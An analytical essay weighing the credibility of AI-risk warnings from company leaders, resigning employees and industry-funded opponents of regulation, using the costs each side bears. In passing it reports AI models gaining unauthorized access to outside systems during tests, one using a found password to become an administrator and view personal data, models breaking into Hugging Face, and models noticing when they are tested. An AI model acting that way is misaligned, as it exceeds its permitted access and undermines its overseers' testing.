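However, danger and usefulness are more closely connected in AI than in air travel. Nobody wants a plane that is more likely to crash, but a bank's security team would pay for an AI model that can find security flaws in the bank's software, and that same ability makes the model frightening. Gioino also reports that Amodei says Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Talk of danger might therefore alarm the public, most of whom already distrust AI leaders, and still help Anthropic win the contracts that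 matter to it.

The theory that these warnings are advertising explains some of them better than others. Saying "Our system could take over the internet" makes a product sound powerful, but the sales value of what Anthropic disclosed to investors in October is harder to see. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator and look at someone's personal information. Embarrassing details like these deserve more credit than predictions that a product will be enormously powerful.

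A company that wanted to capture its regulators and get friendly rules from Washington would hardly have chosen a warning that made an enemy of the White House's AI adviser. Fear could also lead to a law that hurts Anthropic badly, such as a ban on superintelligence. But these points don't rule out regulatory capture as a motive, because a real plan can be risky or fail. The companies might simply have judged that some regulation was coming and that they should help write it.

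### Who would bear the burden

Whether a leader deserves extra credibility is better judged by the measures the leader supports than by guesses about motives. The practical test is whether each measure, if it became law, would mainly burden the leader's own company or its rivals. Support for a measure that mainly burdens the leader's own company is evidence of sincerity. Support for one that mainly burdens rivals shows very little, although the measure may still be a good idea. For example, government inspections of every airline benefit passengers as well as an airline with excellent mechanics.

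The table applies the test to five measures.

| Measure and supporter | Burden on the supporter's company | Burden on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company (Amodei, September 2026) | Moderate, but Anthropic has already accepted it | Moderate, and new for companies that haven't |
| Industry-wide limits on the pace of AI progress (Amodei, September 2026) | Heavy, through delayed products | Equally heavy |
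| Tight controls on exporting advanced chips to China (Anthropic) | Light | Very heavy for Chinese companies |
| Government licenses for the most capable systems (Altman, May 2023) | Moderate for OpenAI, which can afford lawyers and tests | Heavier for newcomers trying to catch up |
| Freedom for states to pass stricter laws, and full liability for harm (Amodei, November 2026) | Heavy | Heavy |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed the first two measures as steps toward a slower pace and added a third, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could report incidents. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies. The commitment is a real burden for Anthropic, since outsiders may find something the company would rather keep private. But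 a law requiring evaluators at every company would add little to that burden.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that the evaluators would be independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. If he is right, the proposals would burden Anthropic less than they appear to.

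The industry-wide limits are harder to classify. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics may see this as a market leader asking the government to freeze the race while he is ahead, but a joint delay would still cost every company money. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 billion from its next model. A six-month delay would cost it $40 billion if its rivals carried on, but only $10 billion if they all delayed too. A leader who sincerely asks for the joint delay is offering to give up $10 billion, which is a large sum but much less than he would risk by acting alone.

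Amodei's offer of a joint delay is meaningful only if he thinks the delay could happen, because he would risk nothing by asking for something impossible. When Anthropic discussed a possible pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that the call wasn't genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis have since endorsed Amodei's essay, which makes a joint delay somewhat less far-fetched and the offer more meaningful.

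Altman's 2023 proposal does worse on the test. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. OpenAI said soon after that smaller companies and open-source projects should be able to work below that level without licenses or audits, which protects start-ups as long as they stay small. A start-up that wanted to overtake OpenAI would have needed the government's permission first. Altman has since accepted a burden that fell on OpenAI alone, when the company paused its model training after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. But he said the incident forced the pause, so it is weaker evidence of his convictions than a voluntary one would be.

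Some people have suggested harder tests of the leaders' sincerity. On the day Amodei published his essay, the software engineer Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model they offer to the public. Competitors could then copy Anthropic's best products for free, so racing ahead would be much less profitable. But criminals could copy them too, and nobody could recall a published model. A leader who truly feared AI would have good reason to refuse, so we could infer little about his sincerity from a refusal.

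### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's private requests to lawmakers are especially good evidence because they show what it asks for when it doesn't expect the public to find out. In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating AI models the way the government regulates airplanes. In a passage that Amadori quotes on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model fails to meet high safety standards. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic also asked Congress that month not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

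The draft set a much higher bar for intervening. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

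Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face incident injured nobody and did minimal economic damage, yet he treated it as a reason to slow the whole industry. The government could hardly have met the standard for blocking the model by citing that damage. It would have had to show that something far worse was imminent.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. On the burden test, the draft would reduce the burden on every large AI company, including Anthropic, and take power away from the states.

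Anthropic defended the draft as a legislative version of ideas it had promoted publicly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its dealings with the federal government, added that the draft didn't include everything the company wants in law and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains. He accepts that a request need not be the company's ideal law, but thinks this one was a bad sign even as a compromise.

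The gap between June and October shows that Anthropic's public statements were a poor guide to what it would ask for in private. It doesn't prove that Amodei was lying in June, since companies have many employees and the people who draft bills worry about what Congress will pass. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill. By late November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These positions would burden Anthropic, but he took them under pressure, so they deserve less credit than if he had taken them in June.

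### Costs that Anthropic has paid

In late October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, the policy nonprofit that received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its message. Amodei answered with a list of actions that had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two lists.

Amodei lists decisions that he says were expensive for Anthropic, including supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees they were expensive but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Refusing Chinese customers, for example, also pleases the US government.

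Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration. The most telling item is a change to Anthropic's safety policy. The company had promised to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its risks were under control. It dropped that promise, which burdened only Anthropic, in a revision. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A few months later, he was asking for a slowdown that would bind every company.

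The largest visible harm to Anthropic has come from its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company wouldn't allow every lawful use of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have so far disagreed about whether the designation was legal. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and has told them that customers may delay or cancel purchases.

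The dispute is a costly signal because Anthropic could have avoided it by changing its terms. The company was trying to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the dispute is good evidence that its leaders will lose money over a principle but only indirect evidence that they believe AI could cause human extinction.

Whatever harm the warnings have done to Anthropic, they haven't stopped it from growing very fast. Its revenue grew 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

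### The filing for investors

The document Anthropic had to file before selling those shares is unusual evidence because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors. Mills reports that its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company also warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

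The State of AI, a news site, argues that such a filing means more than an essay, because a risk factor is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy the stock, whereas talk of extinction had few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand.

The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from leaving out risks much more than it discourages them from including unlikely ones. Shareholders can rarely sue successfully over a risk that the company clearly described, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for warning about human extinction, used 50,400 words to describe its risks. Anthropic had little choice about mentioning extinction, because after years of essays on the subject, leaving it out would have given a future plaintiff a strong argument. A company that privately thought the risk was negligible would have written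 much the same sentence, so the sentence adds little to what Amodei had already said.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic's warnings about extinction were mainly a sales pitch to investors, the filing was the place to make that pitch at length. The brevity suggests that Anthropic's bankers and lawyers didn't expect the subject to attract buyers, which is evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, at least to shareholders.

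In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In September, Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed a legal speed limit on it. A limit on every company would fit both the filing and his warning, since no rival could then pull ahead. If Anthropic slowed down by itself, it would contradict what it told investors.

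Anthropic's leaders have more freedom than most executives to try to stop racing. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. If Anthropic keeps racing, its founders can blame competitors but not outside shareholders, who don't have the votes to force them to.

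## Employees who warn, and those who resign to do so

Few employees can slow an AI company down, but any of them can say publicly that they are worried, or resign. Listeners tend to find those who resign more credible because they assume that leaving meant giving something up. How much people gave up varies widely among the best-known resignations.

### What three resignations cost

Hinton gave up little by leaving Google in May 2023. He was 75 and told interviewers that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on Google, and that Google had behaved very responsibly. His warning was persuasive mainly because he had changed his mind. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and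 no longer thought so.

Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. In June 2024, the *New York Times* put the figure at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

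In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. Within days the company dropped it and told most former employees that it would not enforce promises they had already made. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing in the end.

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they can keep any shares. Some accounts say he was there for only six weeks, which would also have been too short.

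Nobody has published the value of the shares Coxon gave up. Alexander thinks he "likely" gave up millions, but a total like that probably includes shares he could have earned only by staying for years. To take a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares spread evenly over four years, two more months of work would have earned him the first $500,000. The other $3.5 million would have been pay for work he never did, which anyone who quits a job gives up. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked money he had already earned.

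Coxon said, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he spent most of the past three years at OpenAI and still owns shares in it, which may well be worth more than the Anthropic shares he missed. Owning OpenAI shares makes his accusation against the company somewhat more credible, because he could lose money if people believe it.

### What a sacrifice proves

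How strongly a sacrifice shows sincerity depends on what the speaker expected to lose. Kokotajlo could hardly have known that OpenAI would back down within weeks of a news story, so his refusal is about as good a sign of sincerity as if the company had kept the shares. The loss also has to be large for that person, and half a million dollars means less to somebody who already has several million in another company's shares.

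When judging what a speaker gave up, listeners should also subtract whatever the speaker expected to get in return. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike received when he resigned in 2024 from OpenAI, where he had led a safety team. Coxon told *TIME* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI. Donors are giving more to such work than ever. A skeptic could say that Coxon gave up some shares in exchange for fame and a new career.

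But he would have had to expect the fame. Leike was much better known, and paddo's figures imply that Leike's resignation drew about 6 million views. Business Today (2026) reported in February that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned with a letter warning that humanity's wisdom was not keeping up with its power. His resignation did not set off a national argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Coxon was repeating what others had already said. A researcher thinking of quitting in early September could reasonably have expected a week of modest attention.

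Anyone who resigns from an AI company now knows that a few posts can reach more than 100 million people and that well-funded nonprofits are hiring. The same warning from a similar person is therefore slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than it was in September.

Someone devoted to a cause might even make a sacrifice because it persuades people. Quitting two months before a payout made Coxon's story more persuasive. This hardly counts against his sincerity, since only someone who cared about the cause would give up money for it this way. But the loss of his shares doesn't show whether he learned anything at Anthropic that he hadn't believed before he got there.

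### Ben Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, took jobs at AI companies with that worry in mind, and chose when to go public with the help of a network experienced in handling the media. Goertzel rejects the popular account, in which a programmer took a fresh look at what he was building and quit in alarm.

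Goertzel's evidence is mostly biographical. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Goertzel calls the exact sum "online gossip", because the records of who received what no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, has for years advised young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

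A $20,000 scholarship can't explain why Coxon would give up shares in Anthropic four years later, and Goertzel doesn't suggest that it does. He says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and praises his technical ability. He accuses Coxon of something closer to bias than to dishonesty, which is that he already expected the worst and interpreted what he saw inside the companies accordingly.

This is a good objection, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that conditions inside the AI companies would alarm a careful observer. Suppose also that an employee who joined with no opinion would resign in protest 5% of the time if conditions were alarming and 0.5% of the time if they were not. The resignation is ten times as likely if conditions are alarming, so it should raise the listener's estimate to 53%. An employee who joined already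 convinced might resign 30% of the time if conditions were alarming and 20% of the time if they were not. That resignation should raise the estimate to only 14%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would also make the first resignation stronger evidence than the second. A listener who took Coxon for the first kind of employee should be much less impressed after reading Goertzel.

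The objection also covers Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting at nonprofits, including AI Impacts, before he joined OpenAI. But it applies mainly to forecasts, because an employee's earlier opinions about extinction have less effect on a report of what the company did or what colleagues said.

Coxon reported little that he had seen himself. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to. He did report that AI models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. The second claim made the news, and colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed it within a day, so it no longer depended on his word alone.

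Other insiders fit the popular story better than Coxon does. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI. A few hours before Coxon's posts, Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. His statement is much milder than Coxon's, but a senior manager's first doubt is the kind of evidence that Goertzel finds missing.

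Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level general intelligence. He founded SingularityNET, a project to develop AI on a decentralized network, which raised money in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency. A pause or ban on advanced AI would threaten that work, so he gains if the public dismisses people like Coxon. But he also competes, in a small way, with the companies Coxon attacked, so he has some reason to welcome the criticism. He had rejected the safety movement's ideas in print long before September, so by his own standard he had already made up his mind when he assessed the resignation. His argument still holds up fairly well, because most of it rests on dates and affiliations that readers can check.

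### Speaking up and staying

Two of the colleagues who backed Coxon were Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

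Both men kept their jobs, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some conclude that they can't be very worried, or that they are protecting their salaries and shares. Others think they deserve extra credit for criticizing their employer while it still had power over them.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they carry on, they may be taking part in something terrible. A worried employee could therefore either stay or leave. Benton left for METR, which refuses money from AI companies.

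The extra credibility an employee's warning earns depends on whether the employer minds it. Hubinger's figure hardly defied Anthropic, since Amodei's own estimate runs from 10% to 25%, and within days Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. That was riskier to say, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and because finding such a plan is a large part of Hubinger's own job. Saying it might help him get a bigger budget, but few managers would seek money by saying their own department is failing.

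Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for Hubinger's sincerity by pointing out that he has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it. As with company leaders who were worried early, this is a good reason to think he isn't lying, but it doesn't address whether he is biased. Early worry may also explain Marks's remark about seniority. Senior staff know more about the technology, which would make their concern informative. But many of them joined Anthropic when it was a small company founded by people who feared AI, so they may have been the most worried to begin with.

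The largest group of employees to speak without leaving signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It had 1,171 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by September. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

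Signing the statement carried little risk. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and according to Axios, Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. An OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the boss, along with a thousand others. The statement is good evidence that this opinion is common and respectable inside the companies, but it doesn't show that 1,171 people took a risk to express it.

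The 76 signers who added personal comments took slightly more risk than the others. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people must coordinate to slow it down to survive.

| Speaker | Cost of speaking | Stake that remained | View before taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Little, as he was close to retirement | His reputation | Thought the danger was decades away |
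| Kokotajlo | Risked about $2 million, apparently lost nothing | His new nonprofit, and any OpenAI shares he still holds | Already worried |
| Coxon | First Anthropic shares, of unknown value | OpenAI shares, and a planned career in advocacy | Already worried, according to Goertzel |
| Hubinger | Possible trouble at work | His job, and presumably Anthropic shares | Already worried |
| July signers | Almost nothing | Their jobs, and in many cases shares | Varied |

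Of the three who resigned, Hinton gave up the least, but he is the one who reports having changed his mind, so his warning is the most likely to reflect something he learned. A listener who ranks insiders by the size of their sacrifice would put him last.

### Bengio's appeal to leave

In October, Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking worried employees to quit. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model, and that the chief executives talk about the danger without acting as if they could do anything about it.

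Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He believed what he needed to believe to keep working, until ChatGPT made that impossible. His account is a clear example of bias without dishonesty. It suggests that some employees who stay have reasoned themselves into staying, though it is weaker evidence about any one of them. Bengio admits that there are "real reasons" to remain, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

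Bengio also needs staff for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He tells his readers that it lacks time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Some of the people he persuades to resign will presumably apply to him for a job, which is a reason to give his career advice somewhat less weight. But he discloses the connection in the letter, and with that much money he could have hired engineers without urging anyone to quit on principle.

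If many people took his advice, outsiders would find it harder to learn what goes on in the companies. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them seriously worried, and 250 of those leave. Only 50 of the remaining 750 are worried, down from 30% to about 7%, and the company can truthfully say that few of its researchers are concerned. The 250 who left can speak more freely, but they no longer see unreleased models, and their knowledge soon goes out of date because the field moves fast. Benton, who left, complains that nobody outside the companies can see the most advanced work.

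### The warnings nobody hears

The insiders the public hears from are not a representative sample. OpenAI's old exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company and, according to Vox, even from admitting that the agreement existed. An outsider who noticed that few former employees complained publicly would have found this mildly reassuring, with no way of knowing that they could lose their own shares if they spoke out.

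In June 2024, a few weeks after that story broke, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, and Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks from AI involve nothing illegal.

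The letter asked AI companies to drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they had already earned. It also asked them to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to have a culture that tolerates open criticism, and to promise not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later, hundreds of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. The climate had changed by then, but the request was also different. The 2024 letter made accusations against the employers, while the employers' own chief scientists headed the list of signatories in 2026.

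OpenAI's clause is gone, but employees still face other pressures to stay quiet. Ordinary confidentiality terms cover most of the new information an employee could give outsiders. Unvested shares give a worried employee a reason to keep waiting. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their own managers, but it doesn't protect posts on X. Some people stay quiet without any pressure. Coxon told *TIME*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and that the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

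A listener who hears ten employees warn about AI can't tell how many are worried without knowing what share of worried employees speak up. The total would be 20 if half of them do, and 200 if one in 20 does.

Former employees' silence can hide a lack of concern as well as warnings. Someone who leaves an AI company content has nothing to announce, and no newspaper will interview her about it. Alexander counts "dozens" of people who left AI companies to warn about the danger, but the companies have employed many thousands, and some of those who left quietly must have thought the danger was exaggerated. Confidentiality terms and unvested shares make insiders look calmer than they are. Demand for alarming stories has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which is larger.

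An independent organization could run an anonymous survey of everyone who works at the main AI companies, including those who didn't volunteer an opinion. It could ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they thought before they were hired, and whether anything they have seen at work changed their minds. The survey would directly test Marks's claim about senior staff. It would also address Goertzel's argument, because employees who arrived unworried and became alarmed would show up in the results whether or not they resigned. The companies would have to give the organization a full list of staff and promise to publish the answers, whatever they were.

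## Investors and the funded opponents of AI regulation

People who call AI warnings exaggerated have backers too, and US election law makes some of those backers easy to identify. A super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also campaign, but usually doesn't have to name its donors. Both sides of the fight over AI regulation use both kinds of group.

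### Who pays

The biggest network opposing strict rules is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with a planned budget of $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a required filing with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.1 million in donations by the end of 2025. The only donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $25 million; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each; and the AI search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000.

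The donor base hardly widened in the election year. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker by the writer Molly White, puts the network's total receipts at $80.8 million. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million of that, or 93%. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reported that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the same amount again.

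Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks had endorsed, planned a $100 million midterm effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026), published in March. In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* could find no record of any election spending, and a YouTube video from the group had 15 views. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, reported in November that the money had never appeared. A company filing in Utah lists three directors, two of whom are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it is not a donor and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Because the group is a 501(c)(4), outsiders can't check who its donors are. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which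 gives it a reason to scrutinize Sacks, but anyone can look up the Utah filing.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and that Amodei had given $1 million to its super PAC. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, and Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. The gift can still free up money for elections, because the nonprofit can use it for other expenses and have more of its other donors' money left.

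Calling one network "anti-regulation" oversimplifies its position. According to the article from Lieu's office, both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children, and disagree most about whether federal law should override state law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from the industry, but that total combines Anthropic's money with Andreessen's, so it can't show how much anyone spent on opposing regulation.

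### What the money bought

Much of the advertising made no claim about whether AI is dangerous. Before a Texas primary, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement didn't explicitly mention AI, and came closest when it praised Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, another arm of the same network told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". A network that praises one candidate for supporting Trump's movement and another for resisting it is choosing whatever message will win, so its advertisements are not evidence of what its donors believe.

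The money may have influenced candidates more than voters. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, when he ran for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about the issue. But other politicians could see that writing an AI safety law might prompt an $8 million campaign against them. If some of them decided to say nothing about AI as a result, listeners can't adjust for the money's influence, because they have no statement to discount.

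By the autumn the strategy was going badly. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in one of those races, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed against a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

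Some of the money did pay for messages about AI. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, ran a campaign through social media influencers, which WIRED described in an article republished by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 followers that it was important to invest in American AI. She labeled the video as an advertisement but didn't name the sponsor, so her followers had reason to discount what she said but couldn't tell which way the sponsor wanted to sway them.

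Private lobbying, which doesn't require persuading the public, seems to have achieved more than any of this. In May 2026 Trump suddenly postponed an executive order that would have set up government testing of advanced AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading him.

### What three prominent critics own

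Marc Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, along with many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Almost all of these would lose if governments slowed AI down, so his opposition to a slowdown deserves a large discount. His complaint about regulatory capture deserves a smaller one because his interests there are mixed. If expensive licenses protected OpenAI from competitors, he would gain on his OpenAI shares and lose on the start-ups, though the losses would probably be larger because the firm depends on new companies.

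Sacks has more holdings and publishes less about their value. The *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his government disclosures in November 2025, 449 of them with some tie to AI. Sacks denied using his office to enrich himself, and White House ethics officials had given him waivers to do the job. The count is a rough measure of his interest in AI, because even a small stake in a software company that has added a chatbot counts as one tie. But companies that buy AI generally want it to keep getting better and cheaper, so stakes in them give Sacks a reason to oppose a slowdown even if he owns nothing in the companies that would have to slow down.

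Yann LeCun has a financial interest in his argument against large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. He has long said that they can't reach human-level intelligence, and that fears about them are therefore overblown. After leaving Meta, he founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. If investors believe him, they have a reason to move money from the companies that make language models to his own. He made the argument years before he founded the company, which is good evidence that he means it, just as early statements are for Amodei and Altman. He could still be biased, though, because he has staked both his scientific reputation and his company on the claim.

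Even if LeCun is right that language models will stall, the machines he hopes to build instead could still be unsafe.

### The posts that followed Coxon's resignation

Model Republic's study, published on 25 September 2026, has the most data of any attempt to trace the critics' side. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. The frequency of all nine jumped immediately after Coxon resigned.

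Johnston found that much of the discussion came from, or was amplified by, accounts linked to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. These links are real, and readers of the posts would have been right to consider them.

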